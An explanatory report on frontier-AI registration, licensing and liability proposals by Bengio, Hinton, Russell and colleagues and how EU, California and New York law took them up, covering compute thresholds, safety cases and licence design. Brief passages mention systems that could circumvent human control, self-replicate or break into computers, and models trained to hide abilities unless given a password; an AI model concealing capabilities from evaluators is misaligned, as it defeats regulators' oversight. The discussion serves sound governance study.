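# Licensing and liability for frontier AI: what senior scientists proposed and what legislators did with it

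## What are registration, licensing and liability, and who are the scientists behind them?

Registration, licensing and liability are legal tools for controlling risky activities. Registration requires people to tell the state what they are doing, licensing requires them to get permission first, and liability requires them to pay for harm they cause. Governments have long applied them to cars, medicines and consumer goods. Since 2023 a group of prominent AI researchers has asked governments to apply the same tools to frontier AI, meaning the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The duties would fall mainly on developers, the companies that train such models, and less on the businesses that build products on the models or the people who use them.

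The group's main joint statement is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper with 25 authors. It first circulated as a preprint in October 2023, and *Science* published a revised version in May 2024.

### The three remedies

Registration requires people to give the state specified information, but not to get its approval. A car owner reports a name, an address and the car's identification number, and an official enters them in the vehicle register without judging whether the owner needs the car. The police can later use the entry to trace a number plate, and a manufacturer can use the register to find every owner of a model with bad brakes. A register of frontier AI would hold information on models and developers. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by researchers from universities,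 think tanks and AI companies, that regulators who lack such information may aim at the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. Registering a dangerous model makes it safer only if someone reads the entry and has the power to act on it.

Under a licensing rule, the law forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. For example, a company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator has examined the trial results and approved it. The company carries the burden of proof, and delay keeps both harmful and effective medicines off the market. For frontier AI, developers could need a license to release a model or to train one. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI work, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and milder rules look inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out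 of proportion to the risk.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. If the lid of a new pressure cooker flies off and scalds the cook, the cook can sue the manufacturer. Whether the cook wins can depend on which kind of liability applies.

Under negligence, the manufacturer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping a safety test that other manufacturers run. If it took reasonable care, the cook bears the loss, even if the burn is severe.

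Under strict liability, a manufacturer whose faulty lid injures a cook pays for the harm, however careful it was. The cook has to prove that the lid was defective and that it caused the injury, but not that the factory's testing was inadequate.

The difference between negligence and strict liability may be modest for pressure cookers, since engineers broadly agree on how to test them well, but it could be large for frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A developer could therefore test diligently, miss the danger, release the model and owe nothing under negligence for the resulting harm, but would have to pay under strict liability.

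A lawsuit also needs a defendant, and several parties handle an AI model before it harms anyone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to public bodies such as regulators. Holding developers responsible fits product liability, which places responsibility on those closest to the design choices. But the respondents were judging who ought to answer for the harm, and a court would still need proof that the developer's choices caused it.

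Registration and licensing apply before any harm has happened, and liability applies afterwards, although a company that expects lawsuits may take more care from the start. Legislators can also set safety or disclosure rules and let a regulator fine a developer for breaking them, even if nobody has been hurt and the developer never needed a licence.

### How a law picks out a frontier model

A register or licensing rule has to specify which models it covers, and "the most capable models" is a poor definition for a statute. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, but they conceded that this was too imprecise for regulators to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them by performance, including any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the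 art on a broad set of tests. That is easier to check, but only once the model exists, and a company about to spend a hundred million dollars on training wants to know beforehand whether the law will apply.

Legislators have mostly responded with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines this as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of a measurable quantity receives more scrutiny. The usual quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

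A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.052. "Floating point" means that the computer stores each number as a run of digits plus an exponent that fixes where the point goes, much like scientific notation. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, and training means adjusting them repeatedly as the model processes data. Each round of adjustment takes a vast number of multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, regardless of how fast the machines run.

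The most common threshold in American law is 10²⁶ operations. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum per second, they would need about 400 million years to reach it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one NVIDIA A100, a chip many developers have used for training, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single chip would take about 10,000 years to reach the threshold.

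Developers reach 10²⁶ operations by running thousands of chips at once. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost on the newer H100 chip. He assumed that a well-run training job gets 40% of the chip's top speed and that an hour on one chip costs $2. The job would then take 34.7 million chip-hours, or roughly ten weeks on 20,000 chips, and cost $69 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs raised the estimate to $104 million. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, which would cost about $10 million on the same assumptions. Clark predicted that the EU's threshold would cover more companies than its regulators expected.

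Heim and Koessler's main reason for counting operations is that the count is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found regular patterns, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises, and capabilities tend to improve as the errors fall. They add that a developer can estimate the count before training begins, that a company renting out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's secrets, and that, because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms and university laboratories.

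They also called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. A threshold that nobody adjusts gets cruder with time, because it will cover models that no longer stand out and miss smaller ones that have caught up. Bengio and colleagues estimated that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. If that pace held for three years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, more models cross the threshold as developers spend more. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ operations as its trigger for reporting from October 2023. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the first model above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after Donald Trump revoked the order. It projected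 about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

Which operations to count is also disputed. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first run on broad data, because later refinement usually added around 1%. That argument is weaker now. By January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, two other uses of computing power had grown in importance: reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model further by rewarding good results, and the computing that a finished model uses while it works on an answer. California's legislators included more than Heim and Koessler advised. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's current frontier AI law, covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the computing used in answering,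 which the EU's definition also leaves out.

Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then basing the developer's obligations on tests of the model itself. Legislators have added other safeguards.

- In the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, crossing 10²⁵ creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate models on other grounds and can move the threshold.
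- In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law applies, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.
- Some legislators have added money to the test. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, applied to models above 10²⁶ operations whose training compute also cost more than $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. At Clark's 2024 prices those were nearly the same line. As computing gets cheaper they drift apart, and a model could pass 10²⁶ without costing enough to count.

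### The scientists, and what they are expert in

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun. A University of Oxford press release from May 2024, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, described Hinton as the world's most-cited computer scientist. Bengio now holds that position, and in November 2025 he became the first AI researcher with more than a million citations on Google Scholar.

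Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, was the first Turing Award winner from China. He works on the theory of computation, including the mathematics behind cryptography, rather than building AI models. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI.

Gillian Hadfield has a background in law and economics and studies how legal systems can keep up with technology. Hadfield worked on both the 2024 consensus paper and *Frontier AI Regulation*, which lists OpenAI and the University of Toronto among Hadfield's affiliations. Other contributors to that white paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so one of the fullest early cases for licensing came partly from people at companies that might need the licences. The contributors wrote that their employers did not necessarily endorse the paper.

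Lawrence Lessig is a professor at Harvard Law School, known for his work on constitutional and internet law. He joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell in a 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, though he is not an AI scientist and did not co-write the consensus paper.

These people are authorities on different things, though press coverage tends to group them together as "the experts". When Bengio and colleagues write that today's tests cannot rule out dangerous capabilities, they are making a technical claim, and few people are better placed to make it. When they write that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, their case rests only partly on that technical claim. It also depends on whether a public agency could judge the applications, how long it would take, and whether large companies would shape the rules to disadvantage small ones. A Turing Award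 is weak evidence of expertise on those questions. Hadfield's training is more relevant, as is that of Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao, whom the University of Oxford's release groups with Hadfield as legal scholars and social scientists. Most of the other authors are computer scientists. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, writing that it was unclear whether governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI systems reliably.

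Nor does eminence in AI produce agreement. LeCun, with the same Turing Award as Bengio and Hinton, opposed SB 1047.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- October 2023: Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell and others release the preprint "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". On 30 October President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
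- 20 May 2024: *Science* publishes the revised paper by Bengio and colleagues.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.
- December 2025: Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. On 19 December Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, with safety and reporting duties for frontier developers.
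- September to December 2026: Newsom signs two California bills on independent audits of AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a federal ban on superintelligent AI, which has not become law. As December begins, the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

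## What exactly did the scientists ask for?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published two main versions of their joint paper, and their demands changed enough between them that a legislator would have drafted a different law from each. The first version, the preprint *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, came out in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second, the consensus paper, followed in May 2024. Both texts are short, and the preprint's proposals for government action fill about a page, so much of the policy depends on single verbs and adjectives.

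### The preprint and the consensus paper, demand by demand

| Demand | Preprint, October 2023 | Consensus paper, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | "Model registration" | Key information on frontier systems and their data sets, throughout their life cycle |
| Liability | Developers and owners answer for harm they could reasonably foresee and prevent | The same, plus harm that foreseeably arises from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour they cannot predict |
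| Burden of proof | No demand | Developers must show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits |
| Link to capabilities | Safety standards that depend on what a model can do | Requirements that tighten automatically at capability milestones and relax if progress slows |
| Stopping | Governments must be prepared to pause development | Governments must be prepared to halt development and deployment |
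| Licensing | Governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems | The same, with a call to build the capacity now |

Bengio and colleagues first wanted regulators to require "model registration" as one of several measures, along with whistleblower protections, incident reporting, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. They did not specify when a developer should register or what information to provide, so a company could have complied by filing a name and a date on launch day. In an intermediate revision, which still had the old title, they asked for registration of frontier systems "in development", so the duty would start before release. In the consensus paper, they extended registration to data sets and the whole life cycle, and a developer would have to update its entry after retraining or modifying a model. They argued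 in every version that governments know too little about what AI companies are building to regulate them well.

The change to liability is subtler and probably matters more. In October 2023 the scientists wanted developers and owners to be legally accountable for harm that can be "reasonably foreseen and prevented". A defendant could dispute either whether the harm was foreseeable or whether it was preventable. Suppose a company releases an AI system that manages small firms' bank accounts, and the system drains a customer's account in a way that no engineer had imagined. The company can argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

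The 2024 wording removes much of that defence. It extends liability to harm that foreseeably arises from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict. The company may not have foreseen this particular loss, but it knew that it was giving an unpredictable system access to other people's money. The developer's ignorance of what its model would do, which helps it under the preprint's wording, can therefore count against it under the later wording.

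Bengio and colleagues did not ask for strict liability. Under their proposal, a plaintiff would still have to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a developer with good reason to think its system was well understood might owe no damages. They also asked regulators to clarify developers' responsibilities under existing liability law, and they wanted developers to be liable if their safety claims later prove false.

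Those safety claims are part of the largest addition. In the preprint, regulators would get access to advanced systems before release and test them for abilities such as copying themselves or breaking into computers. The intermediate revision made companies responsible for showing that their plans keep risks below an acceptable level. By May 2024 the authors had settled on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Safety cases are already used in aviation. The change follows from the authors' doubts about governments' expertise. A regulator with weak tests will let dangerous models through if models can stay on the market until they are proven dangerous. When developers have to make the case first, weak tests delay them instead, sometimes holding up harmless models.

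The scientists proposed strict rules that would take effect automatically if AI reached a stated capability. Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, and a legislator who expects slow progress has little reason to vote for strict rules that apply today. That legislator can still vote for rules that stay dormant unless AI reaches the milestone. The weak point is measurement. Someone has to establish that a model has reached the milestone, and the scientists concede that current tests can miss a dangerous capability, so the rules might not take effect when they should.

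The intermediate revision changed "pause" to "halt" and added "and deployment". Despite the harsher verb, a halt would also be temporary, because in every version the power lasts only "until adequate protections are ready". The addition may matter more. A government that can pause development can stop a company from training its next model, but it needs power over deployment to keep a finished model off the market or withdraw it.

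The scientists still aimed their heaviest demands at a small number of the most powerful systems, trained on "billion-dollar supercomputers", and warned against undue bureaucracy for small and predictable models and for academic research. They also kept asking large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Until regulation was complete, they still wanted companies to publish if-then commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous capabilities in their systems.

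### Licensing "must be prepared", not introduced

The scientists raised licensing only for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", while their registration and liability proposals apply to the frontier systems that companies are building now. In both versions of the paper, regulators "should require" registration and "should" hold developers accountable. For the future systems, governments "must be prepared to license their development". The preprint gives the example of models that could circumvent human control, and later versions refer to autonomous systems that could do so.

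The authors asked for two of the three remedies immediately, and for the third, licensing, if and when a certain kind of system comes within reach. Some press reports wrongly presented licensing as something they wanted immediately. The mistake is easy to make, because three months before the preprint, two of its authors had asked the US Senate for licences without any such condition. Summaries also make the condition easier to miss. In its press release, the University of Oxford said that governments "must be prepared to take the lead in regulation" for exceptionally capable future systems, then listed licensing first among the measures this includes. A reporter in a hurry could copy the list and leave out the condition.

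The later versions follow the conditional demand for licensing with an immediate one, that governments "should build these capacities now". A state that wants to be able to license AI development in three years needs a statute that allows it, officials who can judge an application, and money to pay them. The University of Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million in 2024 with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison is loose, because the FDA oversees thousands of medicines and other products while the scientists had a handful of AI models in mind, but it does suggest that a government starting from $10 million was not prepared in the sense they meant.

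The paper gives an example of a system that would call for licensing, but it gives no test for recognising one and doesn't specify who should decide. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the same model "could circumvent human control". Building on the paper's automatic milestones, a legislature could address this by passing a licensing law today that takes effect only when a model reaches a defined capability. That would fit both parts of the paper, but the paper doesn't draft such a law or propose the milestone that would activate it.

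### A consensus of 25 people

Bengio and colleagues call their text a "short consensus paper". The consensus is among its 25 authors. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they acknowledge a "lack of consensus" about how to manage extreme risks from AI, as the wider field had not agreed on their plan or any other.

The paper's publicity was less precise. In the University of Oxford's release, Russell described it as "a consensus paper by leading experts", which readers could easily take to mean that leading experts in general agree. The release also made a narrower claim, that such a large and international group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers. That may well be true, but it describes agreement within a group that chose to work together. A survey of a random sample of AI researchers would be better evidence of how widely the field supports licensing.

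The preprint had 24 authors. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, joined for the *Science* version. Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel laureate in economics, died before that version appeared. Four of the authors worked at Chinese institutions, which is unusual for a paper that makes demands of governments, and the others were in Canada, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. About half of all the authors came from three universities, Berkeley, Toronto and Oxford, and none gave an address in Africa, India or Latin America.

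LeCun was not an author of the preprint. Nor were Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on a well-known 2021 paper that called large language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string together likely words without understanding them. Bender and Gebru are among the best-known researchers who think that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does today. The preprint responds to this worry by saying that it is "not a question of either/or".

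No author listed an AI company as a main affiliation. The acknowledgments of the 2024 version show several other ties.

- Pieter Abbeel was an investment partner at AIX Ventures, a firm that funds AI start-ups.
- Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology.
- Gillian Hadfield had been a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, and belonged to advisory groups at RAND and the Partnership on AI.
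- David Krueger had been a research director for the British government's Foundation Model Task Force in 2023, and in 2024 joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit organisation.

The same rules would affect these interests differently. If large developers could afford licensing and small ones could not, it would help a company like OpenAI and hurt an investor in start-ups. Mobileye does not compete to build the largest general-purpose models. The declarations give little reason to think the group was acting for the industry, and much of what it asked for would cost the industry money.

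### What some of the same people asked for elsewhere

The first set of proposals came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, before the preprint appeared. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Bengio and Russell signed the letter but did not write the proposals. In April the institute published a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which is tougher than either version of the scientists' paper.

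On liability, the Future of Life Institute asked governments to hold developers of general-purpose AI "strictly liable" for harm to people, property, communities and society. Where a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised a business to deploy its system, the two could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the full sum from either. The brief's reasoning is a little muddled, because it first proposes a financial cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which is a negligence standard, and then recommends strict liability.

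Two of the brief's measures would work much like a licence for developing AI, though the brief proposes nothing by that name. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before anyone deployed them. Companies would also have to complete a risk assessment before governments allowed them access to the large amounts of computing power needed to train very large models. The brief proposes less on registration. Governments would monitor computing at data centres, require suppliers of large-scale computing to identify their customers, and keep records of safety incidents, but there would be no general register of models.

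The institute wrote the brief on its own account. The letter's signatories signed a call for a pause, though people sometimes attribute the brief's recommendations to all of them. The brief opens with quotations from Bengio, who asks for better ways to audit AI systems, and Russell, who warns against releasing systems that nobody can control. Neither quotation mentions strict liability.

The two scientists' testimony to the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July 2023 shows more clearly what they wanted from legislators. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified alongside them. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that before they spoke, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed possible rules, starting with a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. He and Senator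 Josh Hawley included that idea in a legislative blueprint that September.

Bengio told the senators that regulation "would require licenses for people and organizations", with standard duties to assess and reduce potential harm, and wanted urgent efforts to begin, preferably within months. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) compares access to powerful AI with flying a passenger jet or holding a national security clearance, which states allow only to a few people they have vetted for skill and trustworthiness. Under Bengio's proposal, only licence holders could access the source code of the most capable models or the trained models themselves. This type of licence applies to a person or company, whereas the one in the joint paper applies to the development of a particular class of system.

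Bengio saw a danger that a few licensed corporations would end up with all the power, and suggested that a substantial fraction of licence holders should have to spread the benefits, through public funding or a duty to serve the public good. The same list includes registration of advanced systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio presented such measures as ones governments could or should already enact, without waiting for a more dangerous generation of AI.

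Liability got less attention. It appears in the written testimony only in passing, as one of the incentives that might make developers careful. Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee that regulation and liability would "help a lot", and that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. The committee's record does not show how he reached that figure, so it is best read as a strong opinion.

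Russell also supported licensing unconditionally. In his prepared statement (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), he called "licensing of providers and registration of regulated objects" a prerequisite for effective regulation. The objects could include hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He classed this as urgent regulation for current problems and argued that the burden need not be heavy, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open and about 50,000 new restaurants still open every year.

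The restaurant comparison is a decent answer to complaints about paperwork, but it doesn't help with the harder problem of defining safety. A health inspector knows what a safe kitchen looks like, whereas Russell admitted in the same testimony that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would rule out only the systems that threaten human existence. He wanted to leave that problem with the companies. As with aircraft and medicines, the provider should have to demonstrate safety before selling, and if that proves impossible, "so be it". The joint paper later placed the same burden of proof on companies, more bluntly.

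In the meantime, Russell wanted a short list of forbidden behaviours, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, with removal from the market for any system that showed them. In the long run, he hoped for hardware that would run only programs that carry their own proof of safety. For him, one attraction of this arrangement was that it would not need "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities", so although he supported licensing, he saw it partly as a stopgap.

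Russell's written statement has no proposal on liability. Near the end of the hearing, in a discussion of models that companies release for anyone to download and modify, Russell compared them to enriched uranium sold in supermarkets. If a customer built a bomb from the uranium, Russell said, the corporation that sold it should bear some of the liability, whatever warnings it had printed on the packet. Russell also said that it was "not completely clear where exactly the liability should lie". The analogy is strongest for a product with an obvious catastrophic use. Most AI models have many harmless uses, and the parties in a real case would dispute how dangerous the developer should have known its model was.

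Amodei, for comparison, asked for safety tests that a new model would have to pass before public release. That amounts to approval in advance, though he did not call it a licence and did not mind which agency ran the tests.

By October 2023, Bengio and Russell had both asked for licensing without delay, yet they then coauthored a paper recommending only that governments be ready for it. They may have changed their minds, but a simpler explanation is that 24 people in six countries could agree on less than two people could. If so, the joint paper contains only what the whole group would support, and the testimony is a better guide to what Bengio and Russell would each choose on their own.

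The third group of statements comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, who all co-wrote the joint paper, convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The participants recommended mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of advanced models, which would cover sellers and users as well as developers. The summary in AGORA's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* also includes independent audits and procedures for immediately shutting down unsafe systems.

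Hinton did not sign that statement but signed the next two, according to the organisers' list of signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. At the second meeting, in Beijing, the scientists focused on red lines, meaning things no AI system should be able to do, such as replicating itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

The third meeting took place in Venice in September 2024, weeks after Bengio, Hinton and Russell had written in support of SB 1047. The same four scientists convened it, as the organisers reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). This time the participants proposed an international body to ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, quoted their list as "model registration, disclosure,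 and tripwires". A tripwire is an agreed warning sign that obliges someone to act. Each country would set up its own safety authority to register the AI systems within its borders, according to a news report that Portside reposted.

The measures that AGORA and Quiroz-Gutierrez list from these meetings do not include licensing or liability. Registration is easier for countries to agree on than either. China and the United States have very different courts and different ideas about when a company should need the state's permission, but each can keep a list of the powerful models on its territory without resolving those differences.

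## How would registering and licensing frontier AI work?

A register is easier to set up than a licensing system, and a licensing authority would need one anyway. The authority has to know who is training models before it can identify those doing so without permission.

### What a register would hold

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that American proposals differ on which models should be registered but would require largely the same information about each one. The developer would give its name and describe the model's architecture (the design of its network), size, training process and training data. Registers in other fields usually require people to file before they start and to update the entry after significant changes. Anyone who operated an unregistered model would break the law. Many existing registers also require an official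 to approve the entry, and if the official can refuse, the register is in effect a licensing scheme.

The most practical use of a register is tracing the model behind an incident. Suppose three hospitals report that an AI assistant recommended a lethal dose. An official may need the register to find out whether the reports concern one model or three, whether that version is still running, and whom to call. The official can then tell the developer to warn other customers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a similar system for medical devices. Every manufacturer lists its devices and reports deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and only the riskier devices need further controls, such as approval before sale.

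Guha and colleagues suggest another use for registration, borrowed from clinical trials. A developer that runs twenty safety tests and publishes only the fifteen its model passed makes the model look safer than it is. If the developer had to register each test beforehand, with its data and scoring method, a regulator would notice that five were missing.

Registration and licensing both depend on enforcement. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to post their results in a federal database, and sponsors who report late can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of the trials sampled broke the reporting rules and officials were reluctant to punish anyone. An AI register would be harder to police, because officials can see when a trial result is missing but would need an audit to discover that a description of training data is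 false.

A register can also go out of date. Developers and users can make a finished model more capable by training it a little further or connecting it to other software, so a model that an official rightly left off the register may belong on it a few months later. Requiring more models to be registered could leave officials with too many entries to read. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 120,000 when Guha and colleagues were writing, and a small office that had to read entries for even a few per cent of them would probably miss the ones that mattered.

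### From threshold to revocation

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains an unusually detailed plan for licensing frontier AI. Its stages are based on those the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs, and a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would do the licensing.

Before training a model, a developer would report how much computing power it plans to use. Any project above 10²⁶ operations would need permission to proceed. The agency could also review a smaller project with an unusual design.

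The developer then applies for authorisation to train. It describes the model and the schedule, lists its safety measures, and shows that its data centres can resist theft. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training, and the agency can check those forecasts as the run proceeds. If a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through, and the developer expects it to improve much further, the agency can pause the run. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too low risks such a pause and forecasting too high means paying for security they don't need.

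While the model is being trained, the developer and the agency agree on the requirements the finished model must meet. Aviation rules can be very specific, such as the rule that emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Even so, the Airbus A380 was different enough from earlier aircraft that the FAA added 32 special conditions. Officials regulating AI have few numerical standards like the ten-minute rule, so they would have to rely more on arguments that a model is safe, which a safety case is meant to provide.

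A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that releasing the model will not give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer then sets out the claims that would together make it true, such as that the model's safeguards refuse dangerous requests and that thieves cannot steal a copy that lacks them. Each of those claims rests on evidence, such as a record of specialists trying to break the safeguards or an inspection of the data centre. Critics can challenge any of the claims or the evidence for them.

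This format makes weak reasoning easier to find but doesn't strengthen it. *Certified Safe* mentions a proposal to attach a probability to every claim and combine them. If the top claim depends on ten lower claims that are each 99% likely, it is only about 90% likely, assuming the errors are unrelated.

The agency would check the developer's evidence by repeating a sample of its experiments, without telling the developer which ones, much as FAA pilots fly test aircraft themselves. Officials would have full access to the model, including its internal workings. Anderljung and colleagues also want outside experts to test models, with enough time and access to imitate real users, because a shallow audit gives false assurance.

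The decision need not be a simple yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues describe four outcomes:

- If severe harm is very unlikely, the developer can release the model without special limits.
- If the tests leave real uncertainty, the developer can release it under close watch, perhaps for 12 months, and must keep its weights away from high-risk parties. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model.
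- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer has to check who its customers are and restrict what they can do.
- If the model poses severe risks that nobody can confidently reduce, the developer keeps it locked up and considers deleting it.

The licence would set conditions on how the model could be used, and any use outside them would be illegal. After release, the developer would report accidents and repeat the tests as people found new ways to get more out of the model. Inspectors would visit the developer, and the agency could fine it or suspend or revoke its licence. Revocation works well if customers reach the model over the internet, since the developer can switch it off, but it achieves much less once the developer has published the weights and other people have copies.

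### Permission to train, or only to release?

Most licensing schemes for risky products, including the one for medicines, apply at the point of sale. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for frontier AI. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies often let staff and contractors use it long before the public can. A company might also keep its best model private and use it to design other products.

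A licence to train would apply earlier. It has some precedents outside AI. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights, and most people who keep certain dangerous germs and toxins in the United States must register, pass security checks and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. The drawback is that officials would have to decide before the model exists, based only on the developer's forecasts.

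| Danger | Licence to release | Licence to train |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model has a dangerous ability | Catches it if the tests do | Misses it, unless the forecasts or checks during training reveal it |
| Thieves steal the model before launch | Misses it | Can require strong security beforehand |
| The company uses the model internally | Misses it, unless the law counts internal use as release | Can set conditions, but someone has to enforce them |
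| Users make the model more capable after launch | Catches it only if the licence requires repeated tests | Misses it |
| A developer trains a model in secret | Catches it only when a product appears | Can catch it if data centres report their largest customers |

*Certified Safe* recommends both licences and rates how serious the remaining problems would be. It rates secret training as the least serious, because few data centres can handle such a large job and the spending is hard to hide. It rates secret use as the most serious, because a company could copy the model as soon as a supervised training run ends and use it for its own research without any outward sign. The developer could also submit one model for testing and sell another. Researchers have also trained models to hide their abilities unless the user enters a password.

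Whistleblowers may be the best defence against companies that deceive regulators. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that cut their emissions during laboratory tests, and kept regulators confused with technical-sounding explanations. In August 2015 an employee ignored instructions from supervisors and told the regulators what the devices did. An AI agency could encourage whistleblowers with legal protection and rewards, which is cheaper than putting an inspector in every AI laboratory.

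For decades, American electricity companies needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so they could spend billions of dollars on a plant and then wait years for permission to switch it on. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence that settles most questions before construction. If AI developers needed separate licences to train and deploy a model, they could likewise spend a hundred million dollars on an authorised training run and then wait for permission to release the model. A combined licence would be hard to apply to AI because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training plan, whereas engineers can assess much of a reactor's safety from its design.

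### What a passed test is worth

Some invented numbers help explain why the scientists put the burden of proof on developers. Suppose that one frontier model in ten is dangerous, and that the available tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the tests flag 80 of them and pass 20. The other 900 are safe, and the tests flag 45 of them and pass 855. Altogether 875 models pass, and 20 of those are dangerous:

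P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.02 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

Passing the tests cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.3%. But if developers submitted ten models a year, a dangerous one would still get through about once every five years. That might be tolerable for a product that can burn someone's hand, but it is a poor record for one that could help start a pandemic.

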